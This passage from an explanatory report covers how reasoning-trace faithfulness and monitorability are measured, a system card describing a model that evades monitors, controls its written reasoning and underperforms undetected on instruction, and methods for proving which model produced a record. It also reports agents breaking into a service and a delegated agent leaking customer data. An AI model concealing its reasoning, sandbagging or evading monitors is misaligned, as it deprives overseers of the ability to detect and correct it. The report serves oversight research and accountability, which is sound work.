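Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. A reader applying this principle would have predicted that it would also let the car continue when the testers swapped the sexes, but it chose to swerve into the men.

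Mayne and colleagues also compared the rate of such misleading explanations when a feature changed with the rate when it did not. On breast cancer records, the rate was 1.83 times as high when radiation therapy changed. In predictions of income, the rate was about the same whether or not race, sex or age changed. This suggests that models struggle to describe how they use some relevant facts, rather than that they conceal bias in particular. But the average NSG was only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

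It is unclear how far these results apply to agents. Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about tidy records, where the models had no obvious reason to misreport. An agent's work is closer to the open-ended prompts in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). That study examined unusual behaviour and mistakes, and found that explanations by two Qwen models did not help predictors.

A more basic doubt is whether any of these tests measures faithfulness. *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) draws that conclusion from comparing such metrics with ground truth. NSG, for example, measures whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour. That is valuable, but an explanation can help predict behaviour without describing the computation.

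### Scoring a monitor

Monitorability is easier to define, because a tester can check whether the monitor was right. The standard tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the score as sensitivity times specificity when the tester knows which runs have the property in question. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of runs with the property that it flags, and its specificity is the share of runs without the property that it clears. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0 because its specificity is 0.

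Results from tests with planted hints need a correction, because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint. The tester therefore runs the same question many times with and without it. The table applies the formula for sensitivity, as restated in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), to an invented example.

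| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the hint that give the hinted answer | p₁ | 0.50 |
| Runs without the hint that give the same answer | p₀ | 0.20 |
| Minimum share of hinted answers due to the hint | R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint | f | 0.45 |
| Corrected sensitivity | min(1, f / R) | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
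| Specificity without and with the hint | s₀ and s₁ | 1.00 and 0.81 |
| Monitorability score | sensitivity × √(s₀ × s₁) | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 |

The monitor flagged 45% of the hinted answers. It needed to flag only the answers that were due to the hint, which made up at least 60% of the hinted answers, so its score is 45 out of 60, or 75%.

Other developers now use these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each prompt 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. The developers used one set of responses to choose which cases to score and another set to score them. Had they used the same responses for both, they would have tended to pick cases where the hint seemed to have a strong effect only by chance.

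Bürger and colleagues object to the specificity part of the score. A hint can affect a run without producing the hinted answer, so the tester cannot be sure which runs were unaffected. They therefore report only the corrected sensitivity, but acknowledge that a model could get full marks by listing every fact in the prompt as an influence.

For an investigator, a more important limit is that the formula estimates how many answers the hint caused, but not which ones. In the email case, repeated runs might show that the agent discloses the bank details 50% of the time with the planted instruction and 20% without it. At least 60% of the disclosures made with the instruction present would then be due to it. But the recipient's complaint is about one email, and an investigator could not tell from these figures whether the instruction caused that disclosure.

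### Necessary reasoning can still omit the cause

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the hint tests gave poor results because multiple-choice questions are often easy enough to answer without reasoning, so the text can be mere rationalisation. When a task requires reasoning, they argued, the model has to write its working down, and monitors can read it.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on hard classification tasks, such as choosing between ten thyroid conditions. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. They then sampled 1,000 chains of thought with the patient's full record and 1,000 with one fact, such as sex, removed. They did this twice, to choose cases from one batch and score them on the other. A judge model decided whether each chain of thought used the fact in its reasoning or merely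 repeated it.

With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and a field headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence, so the corrected sensitivity was close to zero.

The patient's sex seems to affect the model's answer mostly by nudging its reasoning towards one diagnosis, without this influence appearing in the words. Bürger and colleagues tested the alternative, that the model reasons about everything else and adds the effect of sex at the last moment. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where it had settled on an answer. They then added the sex to the record, kept the reasoning fixed, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, or 14% for the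 thyroxine field.

The models had at most 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and had no motive to hide anything. Bürger and colleagues still expect reasoning to become readable when a task requires many consecutive steps about what the monitor is looking for. If they are right, a monitor has a good chance of seeing an agent plan a complicated attack but is much less likely to see that an applicant's sex changed a credit decision. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, which is the kind of risk the written reasoning would not reveal.

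### What happens when reasoning gets shorter

Reasoning costs money, so developers train models to do less of it. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied three such training methods to three small models. NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In one setting, the chain of thought became about 70% shorter and NSG dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. In another setting, the chain of thought became 65% shorter and NSG rose slightly.

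Most of the loss came from models becoming less consistent, rather than from words missing from their reasoning. An explanation can't help a reader predict an answer that changes from one run to the next. Before training, one of these models predicted diabetes almost entirely from the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning included this. After training, its reasoning still mentioned glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, and NSG on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

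Monitorability mostly survived. The shortened reasoning still acknowledged a user's opinion or a colleague's suggestion about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. This makes sense because disclosing that a suggestion was followed takes one sentence, while explaining a diagnosis takes many more. The same training damaged one property and left the other largely intact, so the two can change independently.

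### GPT-6 Astra

These experiments used small models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in a leading model compared with earlier models. OpenAI used the Guan tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer reasoning.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. It can do far more than its predecessors without writing any out. In two of the tests, the gap remained even when the texts were equally long. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to medical questions, but the written reasoning gave a plausible medical rationale with no sign of the patient's influence.

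Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve and told them how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. An ordinary log would record that description as the reasoning behind the answer.

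When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection in adversarial tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning about a hard problem inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But OpenAI says the range of such tasks has grown.

A monitor that saw only Astra's actions did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In one test that involved smuggling out confidential figures, the improvement was not reassuring, since it came from Astra hiding the figures in more obvious places. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

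OpenAI released the model because its other tests showed better behaviour. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may well be real, but when a model is harder to monitor, there could be fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some misconduct.

Astra's design attracted more attention than these scores. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) describes press reports that part of the model is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, while a looped one runs some layers several times, so it can compute more before it writes anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and promised more details.

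According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On that account, the loops resemble a moderate increase in layers, which developers have made many times. However, Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but has not found the cause.

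Outsiders could check claims like Pachocki's if developers published enough about their designs. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much computation a model can do in sequence without writing readable text. Anyone who has a model's design can calculate this measure before training starts. It would add an estimate of how much computation a model could leave unwritten to the monitorability tests, which show how much it actually leaves unwritten.

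### When the text looks better and the behaviour doesn't

Training can also lead a model to hide its intentions. Davies and Bearman, citing a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to conceal bad intentions rather than change its behaviour. Anyone who judged such a model by its reasoning would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

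Training that rewards only results can also cause a model's written reasoning to diverge from its behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Young describes, training made models exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Readable reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate account of what a model did. According to Davies and Bearman, Google describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and informative, but calls the model's monitorability "more challenging" than that of past models.

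Deliberately poor work is especially hard to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected, even by monitors designed to look for this. A complete log of tool calls would not help much either, because such work can look the same as an honest failure.

### Can measurements inside the model check the text?

If the written reasoning is unreliable, researchers can examine the computation instead. Developers can record a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it runs. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from these numbers whether the model is representing a particular idea. They can also delete or replace some of the activations and see whether the answer changes.

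In their study of security flaws, Li and colleagues used probes to detect whether the model's reasoning included steps such as tracing the flow of data. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, and a classifier given only the text did about as well. The probes might therefore have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

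Altering the activations gave better evidence. When Li and colleagues removed the pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The pattern seems to affect the verdict, but the difference is modest, and the test covered one step in one kind of task. It does not establish that the rest of the written reasoning is accurate or complete.

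At present, internal measurements can support or undermine a specific claim about a model, but they can't confirm that a chain of thought reflects what the model computed. Bürger and colleagues think that identifying the key factors behind an answer would require significant advances in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. The measurements also require access to the model's internals, which a bank doesn't have if it rents the model its agent uses.

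The bank can answer many questions more simply by changing an input and running the agent again. To find out whether sex affects its agent's credit decisions, for example, it can run the same applications many times with the sex changed. Internal measurements would be most useful where such tests don't work, as when a company wants to know whether an agent tried and failed at a task or didn't try. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, partly in response to Astra's results.

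### Useful reasoning or complete reasoning

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that it doesn't require a complete account of what the model computed. A description of every calculation in the network would be unreadable, and human explanations leave things out too. Bürger and colleagues agree that written reasoning should be an abstraction that mentions the key factors. On this view, the reasoning only has to reveal serious misconduct often enough to be useful for monitoring.

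This is a good argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans. A monitor that catches most of them is valuable even if the text contains little information about how the model chose its words. In the July attack, tool calls alone would have shown that the agents were breaking into Hugging Face, but perhaps not what they were looking for.

The argument is much weaker when the log has to explain one decision to the person it affected. Reasoning that is informative on average can still omit why a particular applicant was rejected. If sex influences a fifth of decisions and the reasoning never mentions it, those applicants will receive plausible explanations that leave out the influence of their sex, which is what they most need to know.

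A rule that accepts logged reasoning as an explanation would therefore accept explanations that may not reflect what the model computed. It would be safer to treat the text as a possible source of leads and require other evidence to support it. That evidence comes mostly from rerunning the model with altered inputs, so companies would have to save the full input and the model version and settings, and keep that version available. They would also have to run each altered case many times, since a single different answer could be due to chance.

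Li and colleagues point out that a provider's summary may remove the hesitation and self-correction in the original text and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A log should therefore at least record whether it contains the raw text or a summary. Proving that a particular model wrote the text is a separate problem. Public reporting of monitorability is another, and Davies and Bearman propose a set of indicators for it.

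If regulators fined companies directly for incriminating reasoning, companies would have a motive to train their models to write reasoning that looks innocent, whether or not the models' behaviour improved. They would have less reason to do so if regulators based penalties on what the agent did and gave credit to companies whose logs helped to expose it.

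## Can an outsider verify which model and run a record came from?

An outsider can check which model and run a record came from if the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, are published. Most leading developers keep their weights secret, which rules out the least demanding checks. Secure hardware works with secret weights but requires trust in the chip makers. Cryptographic proofs also work with secret weights and don't require that trust. In November 2026 developers published systems that can prove the output of models with 30 to 400 billion parameters, using roughly 40 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model.

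### A well-formed record of the wrong run

Suppose the recipient of the disclosed bank details demands the transcript, and the company doesn't want to show the real one. It could run a different model on an edited prompt until the model wrote the same email, then sign that transcript and hand it over. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the signature, though valid, would come from the party under suspicion. Depositing hashes of the record with an outsider on the day of the run would expose a later swap, but not a record that was false from the start.

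The company itself might also be misled, because it rents its model and sees only the text that comes back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. The outputs of 11 services were statistically incompatible with those of the weights Meta had released. A provider saves money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy, and customers seldom notice.

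Verifiable inference means supplying an output with evidence that a particular model produced it from a particular input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes this claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. The provider first commits to W, usually by publishing a hash of the weights, so that it cannot substitute different weights later. Four methods can support the claim.

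| Method | What the provider commits to | What the verifier checks | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | The model version, settings and seed | Whether its own run picks nearly the same tokens | Its own copy of the weights |
| Activation fingerprints | Short summaries of the model's internal numbers, saved during the run | Whether its own run gives nearly the same summaries | Its own copy of the weights |
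| Hardware attestation | A hash of the approved software and model | A statement, signed by the chips, of what they loaded | The chip makers and the physical security of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, without revealing them | A proof that these weights turn this input into this output | The cryptography, and whoever vouches for the commitment |

### Why honest runs differ

Rerunning a model on the same input often produces different text, even when nobody has tampered with either run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling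 in the same batch.

The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores, and everything after that token may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always picking its highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts.

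Most services also add randomness deliberately. In a common method, the software adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so it sometimes picks less likely tokens. The noise is generated from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly, leaving rounding errors as the only source of variation.

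Serving software can also fix the order of the additions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, have adopted this approach. A verifier with identical hardware and software could then require an exact match, but otherwise it would have to allow some difference between the results.

### Choosing a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

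1. The provider returns its text, having committed to the model, settings and seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass. It does not write the text afresh, so one early difference cannot throw off the rest.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded noise to its own scores and finds the token it would have picked.
4. If the provider picked the same token, the position scores 0. Otherwise its score is the gap δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ), where ℓ is the model's score for a token, g the noise, T the temperature (which sets how much the noise counts), v the verifier's token and p the provider's.
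5. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold taken from honest runs.

Suppose δ averages 0.010 per token in honest runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.050 with a cheaper substitute, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging over n tokens divides the standard deviation by √n. To flag only 1% of honest batches, the verifier sets the threshold at 0.010 + 2.33 × 0.10/√n.

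| Tokens averaged | Threshold | Substituted batches caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.057 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.022 | 99.8% |

These figures are calculated as if the averages followed a bell curve. Real scores are skewed, because most are zero and a few are large, so a verifier should measure the threshold on honest runs.

A subtler change takes far more text to detect. If the change raised the average only to 0.015 and left the spread at 0.10, the verifier would need about 8,700 tokens to catch 99% of cases, and a short email has perhaps 200. Averaging the results over a month of emails could show that the provider had been serving a slightly altered model, but not whether the right model wrote the email with the bank details.

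With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. In tests on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR distinguished a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The tolerance also depends on which runs count as honest. For the largest model, differences between two types of GPU hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, at least with the simplest way of averaging. One honest implementation differed from the rest about as much as a deliberately degraded one did, so Karvonen and colleagues left the honest one out of their baseline. They say users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation, which makes cheating harder to hide than a single tolerance for the final text does.

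Rerunning requires no extra computation from the provider, and a verifier can check a random sample of outputs. But the verifier needs the model's weights. METR and Redwood's investigators could not have used this method on the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had shut that model down. Customers can test an open model without sharing seeds by requesting greedy output, in which the model always picks its top-scoring token. A dishonest provider could serve the right model for those requests, though, and a cheaper one for everything else.

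### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Comparing activations gives more information per token than comparing words, because activations usually change even when the chosen word does not. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compact way to do this. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, because rounding errors disturb large values least. Encoding them as a polynomial takes 258 bytes, while saving all the activations would take 262 kilobytes.

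The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 values. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the number format most models use, the check fails if more than 38 exponents differ. It also fails if, among values whose exponents match, the mean mantissa difference is more than 10 units or the median is more than 8.

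Ong and colleagues reported no errors in tests that changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that the fixed threshold failed to detect small changes such as compressed weights. In their alternative, the provider and the verifier shrink the activations with the same random matrix and measure the distance between the results. This method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens, so a single email would be long enough to test.

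A fingerprint shows only that the model *could* have processed the text. An employee could write the email by hand, run the model over it and submit a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining fingerprints with the seeded check, which tests whether the model would have picked those words.

A newer variant does not require the verifier to have the weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every activation in the run, and the verifier asks it to reveal randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying took 12.44 milliseconds, with about 3.4 megabytes of evidence. An older full proof system took 388 seconds to prove the same model's output. The newer method is faster because it checks only a sample of the computation, so a small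 alteration could go undetected. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. An attestation is the hardware's signed statement about which program it loaded. The signing key traces back to the manufacturer. For a language model, the check has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its serving software, including the model's weights.
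2. When the machine starts, the processor and the GPU each measure what they have loaded and sign the result.
3. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements with the published hash.
4. The attested software signs each output together with its prompt.

Without the last step, the verifier would know only that the approved model was running somewhere, and the email could have come from another machine.

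Confidential computing slows models only slightly when the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. For a 229-billion-parameter model, the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, throughput fell by 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the protection was secure without testing it.

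The security of this kind of hardware is doubtful. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), its makers have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. That may be acceptable when a customer wants protection from a cloud company's software, but it is a poor choice when the operator is the suspect, because the operator has the machine in its own building. Song adds that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

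### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that the committed weights produce the given output from the given input.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose a server is asked to multiply the matrix W = [2 1; 0 3] by the vector x = (4, 5) and returns y = (13, 15). The verifier has secretly chosen random numbers e = (7, 2) and stored e·W = (14, 13). It then checks that e·y = 7×13 + 2×15 = 121 equals (14, 13)·x = 14×4 + 13×5 = 121. If the server had returned (13, 14), the first sum would be 119 and the check would fail. With large random numbers, a server without access to e has almost no chance of passing with a wrong answer.

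*Maverick* (2026) describes a way for a client to check a server's matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's computation. For the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of about 400, and the server does no extra computation. But the client has to take part while the model runs, so a third party could not use this method to check an old log.

Full proof systems express the whole computation as equations and produce a file that anyone can check later. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it tested on the same Llama model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an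 ordinary processor. Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load. The provider also needs 39 minutes to make a commitment to the weights that covers about 16 million requests.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists FlashProve's restrictions. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, whereas many transcripts from the July attack ran to millions. The model must be a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The proof covers only a version of the model that computes with whole numbers and always picks the top-scoring token.

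The last restriction means that a provider cannot run its model normally and prove the output afterwards. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Full matches are unlikely because the two versions' first choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than 0.1% of the time, even at the lower rate. FlashProve offers a looser test that tolerates some mismatches, but passing it does not prove how the text was produced.

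Solberg's own system, Sable, proves longer texts and covers random sampling. For Qwen2.5-32B, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number version of the model. The 4,096-token proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends them for auditors of open models. The provider also has to serve the whole-number version, which picks the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

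Song's *FlashProve-Next* instead lets the provider run its ordinary model and proves a random sample of the computation to within rounding error. Its default settings are meant to catch a provider that swaps the whole model, but a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That is tolerable for a customer worried about paying for the wrong model, but a provider could change the address on an email by replacing only a few tokens. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much proving work.

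### Proving what a tool returned

A proof of inference takes the model's input as given. If the log contains a reply attributed to the payment service, the proof can show that the model wrote its email after reading the reply, but not that the payment service sent the reply. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from *FlashProve-Next*'s guarantees.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software executing an agent's tool calls sign a receipt for each one. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that never took place. The operator does have access and could forge one, so receipts protect the operator from fabrication by its model but don't protect the public from fabrication by the operator.

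To verify a record, an outsider needs a signature from the service the agent used. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the outcome, the time, a reference to the agent's authorization token, and hashes of the request and result. An investigator can hash the result in the company's log and compare that hash with the one in the receipt. If the company has changed "refund pending" to "refund sent", the hashes will differ.

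Many services will not issue receipts soon. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an alternative called zkTLS, which builds on the encryption that websites already use. The agent's software records the encrypted session and proves that certain data appeared in the server's reply, without revealing the rest. In an ordinary session, though, both ends hold the same secret keys, so the client could forge a reply. Preventing this generally requires a third party to take part in the connection, and the verifier must trust that party not to collude with the client.

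In the email case, the bank details came from the company's own database. Receipts are least useful for this tool, the one that mattered most, because the company would sign them itself. Even a receipt from an independent service proves only what the service returned, not that it was true.

### The email after every check succeeds

Suppose the model's provider proves every step of the run, and someone else supplied the seed. Suppose also that the payment service and the mail provider supply signed receipts, and the email in the log matches the recipient's copy. The investigator can then rule out the use of a different model, a hand-edited email and a made-up refund status. If the customer's file contained a planted instruction, the company could not have deleted it from the model's input afterwards without making the proof fail.

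A company that could choose its own seed might rerun the agent until it produced a convenient transcript. Song notes that a proof shows only that the provider has a valid computation, which may not be the one that ran on the day. Matching the email to the recipient's copy rules out some alternatives, but a prompt edited to look better might produce the same short email.

Three of the investigator's questions would still be open:

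- **Is the log complete?** Each proof covers one output. The company could leave out the blocked first draft, and every remaining proof would still pass.
- **Is the reasoning faithful?** The proof shows that the model wrote its stated reasons, not that they include what caused the disclosure.
- **Did anyone authorise the email?** The employee's click happened outside the model, so the proof does not cover it.

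### Whether any rule requires this

Neither the AI Act's logging articles nor the California and New York incident laws require a provider to prove which model produced a record. The European draft standard on logging comes closest. It would call for logs detailed enough to verify that a system matched the version placed on the market, but not for cryptographic evidence, so an authority would apparently rely on the provider's own entries.

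*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an international agreement under which developers would cryptographically commit their models and scaffolds to at least one independent body. Proving which version of a model is running attracted considerable attention at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, and the organisers describe it as technically tractable and commercially useful. Anthropic, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), expects the technique to help auditors and regulators. But FlashProve is an unmaintained research release, and Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic will use it in its commercial services.

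A regulator such as the AI Office may not need a proof, because it can demand access from the companies it supervises and could use it to rerun the model at little cost. The person whose bank details leaked can't demand that access, so they would need a proof that can be checked without the model's weights. They would also need to know which model the commitment stands for. As Ticong points out, that information has to come from a trusted party other than the service being checked. The current rules include no public register of such commitments.

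## Can an action be traced through agents of several organisations?

Investigators can trace an action through several organisations' agents only if each organisation recorded its part and the records share identifiers. The two main protocols for connecting agents can carry such identifiers, but neither requires companies to keep them. Proofs of which model ran can't replace these records, because each proof covers a single run at a single company.

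### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a furniture shop needs 40 sofas delivered. The manager gives the job to the shop's buying agent, which asks a logistics firm's agent to arrange it and sends the customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The logistics agent searches a public directory of tools for an address checker to correct any misspelt addresses, picks one that the firm has never used, and sends it the whole list. The checker's operator keeps the list on an unprotected server. A week later, fraudsters start phoning the customers, and one customer complains to the shop.

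| Party | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The manager's instruction, the customer list, the message to the logistics agent, the reply "delivery booked" | The address checker, or any sign that the list went further |
| Logistics firm | The shop's request, the call to the address checker, the corrected addresses | Which request led to the call, why the agent chose this tool, the manager's name |
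| Address checker's operator | A request from the logistics firm's account, the list, later downloads by unknown visitors | The shop, the purpose of the request, any limits on using the data |

The shop's log ends at the hand-off, so the shop can't tell the customer where the list went next. The logistics firm recorded both the shop's request and the call to the address checker, but no field links the two records, so the delegation chain breaks there. If the firm's agents handled 200 requests that hour, the call could belong to any of them. An investigator could link them by matching the addresses, but only if the firm saved the arguments of its tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave that off by default.

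An investigator who starts from the leaked file reaches the same gap from the other side. The checker's operator can name the logistics firm as its customer but has never heard of the shop.

For a similar chain, Nian and colleagues point out that a log may also omit that the agent chose the tool while running. If the firm's staff had approved the address checker in advance, an investigator would ask how they vetted it. If the agent had found the tool itself, the investigator would ask why the firm let the agent send customer data to unvetted tools.

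### One organisation in charge, several, or none

In August the Australian government published a framework for such cases, which it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
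- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and share some infrastructure.
- In open environments, agents meet strangers, and no authority binds them all.

The delivery involves all three. The shop governs its own agent, and a contract could set common rules for the shop and the logistics firm. The logistics agent picked the address checker from a public directory, which moved the job into an open environment, probably without anyone at either company deciding to do so.

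Reid and colleagues also distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies whoever authorised the agent's action. For the delivery, principal attribution may have no satisfying answer. The manager authorised a delivery and the logistics firm let its agent use tools, but perhaps nobody authorised sending customers' phone numbers to this operator.

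The controls they recommend depend on who is in charge. A single organisation can log the whole chain, including hand-offs, and decide in advance who is responsible for each part. Several organisations need a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log, to which each adds signed records of its own agents' actions. In open environments, they advise treating every counterparty as untrusted and restricting agents to approved tools. Restricting the tools would have prevented the leak but made the agent less flexible.

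The framework draws on published research and interviews with companies, not on a test of the controls as a package. According to the framework, organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose in mid-2026. Agents from the company HappyRobot already negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL, but mostly with humans. The delivery case therefore goes slightly beyond current practice.

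### Identifying the agent and its owner

A product or model name is not enough to identify an agent, because the logistics firm may run hundreds of copies at once. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy a persistent identifier, linked to a named person who is accountable for its configuration and behaviour.

Tracing an action can fail when several agents share one account, or when an agent serves many employees without recording whose task it is doing. Existing standards can fix both problems inside a company. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes two that could also help between companies. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity that other software can check cryptographically. Decentralised identifiers let an agent prove its identity without a central registry.

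A genuine identifier may still not lead to an agent's owner. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. One owner can also use many identities to fake a good reputation, which is called a Sybil attack. The address checker might have had hundreds of good reviews in the directory, all from its operator's own agents.

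Nobody can compel the owners of independent agents to identify themselves. Large platforms can issue identifiers to the agents they host, but someone running an agent on a home computer has no such issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this with HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use. HTTPS needed a similar issuer until Let's Encrypt began providing free certificates automatically, and its use then became nearly universal. They found no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the funding to create one.

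### Passing on limited authority

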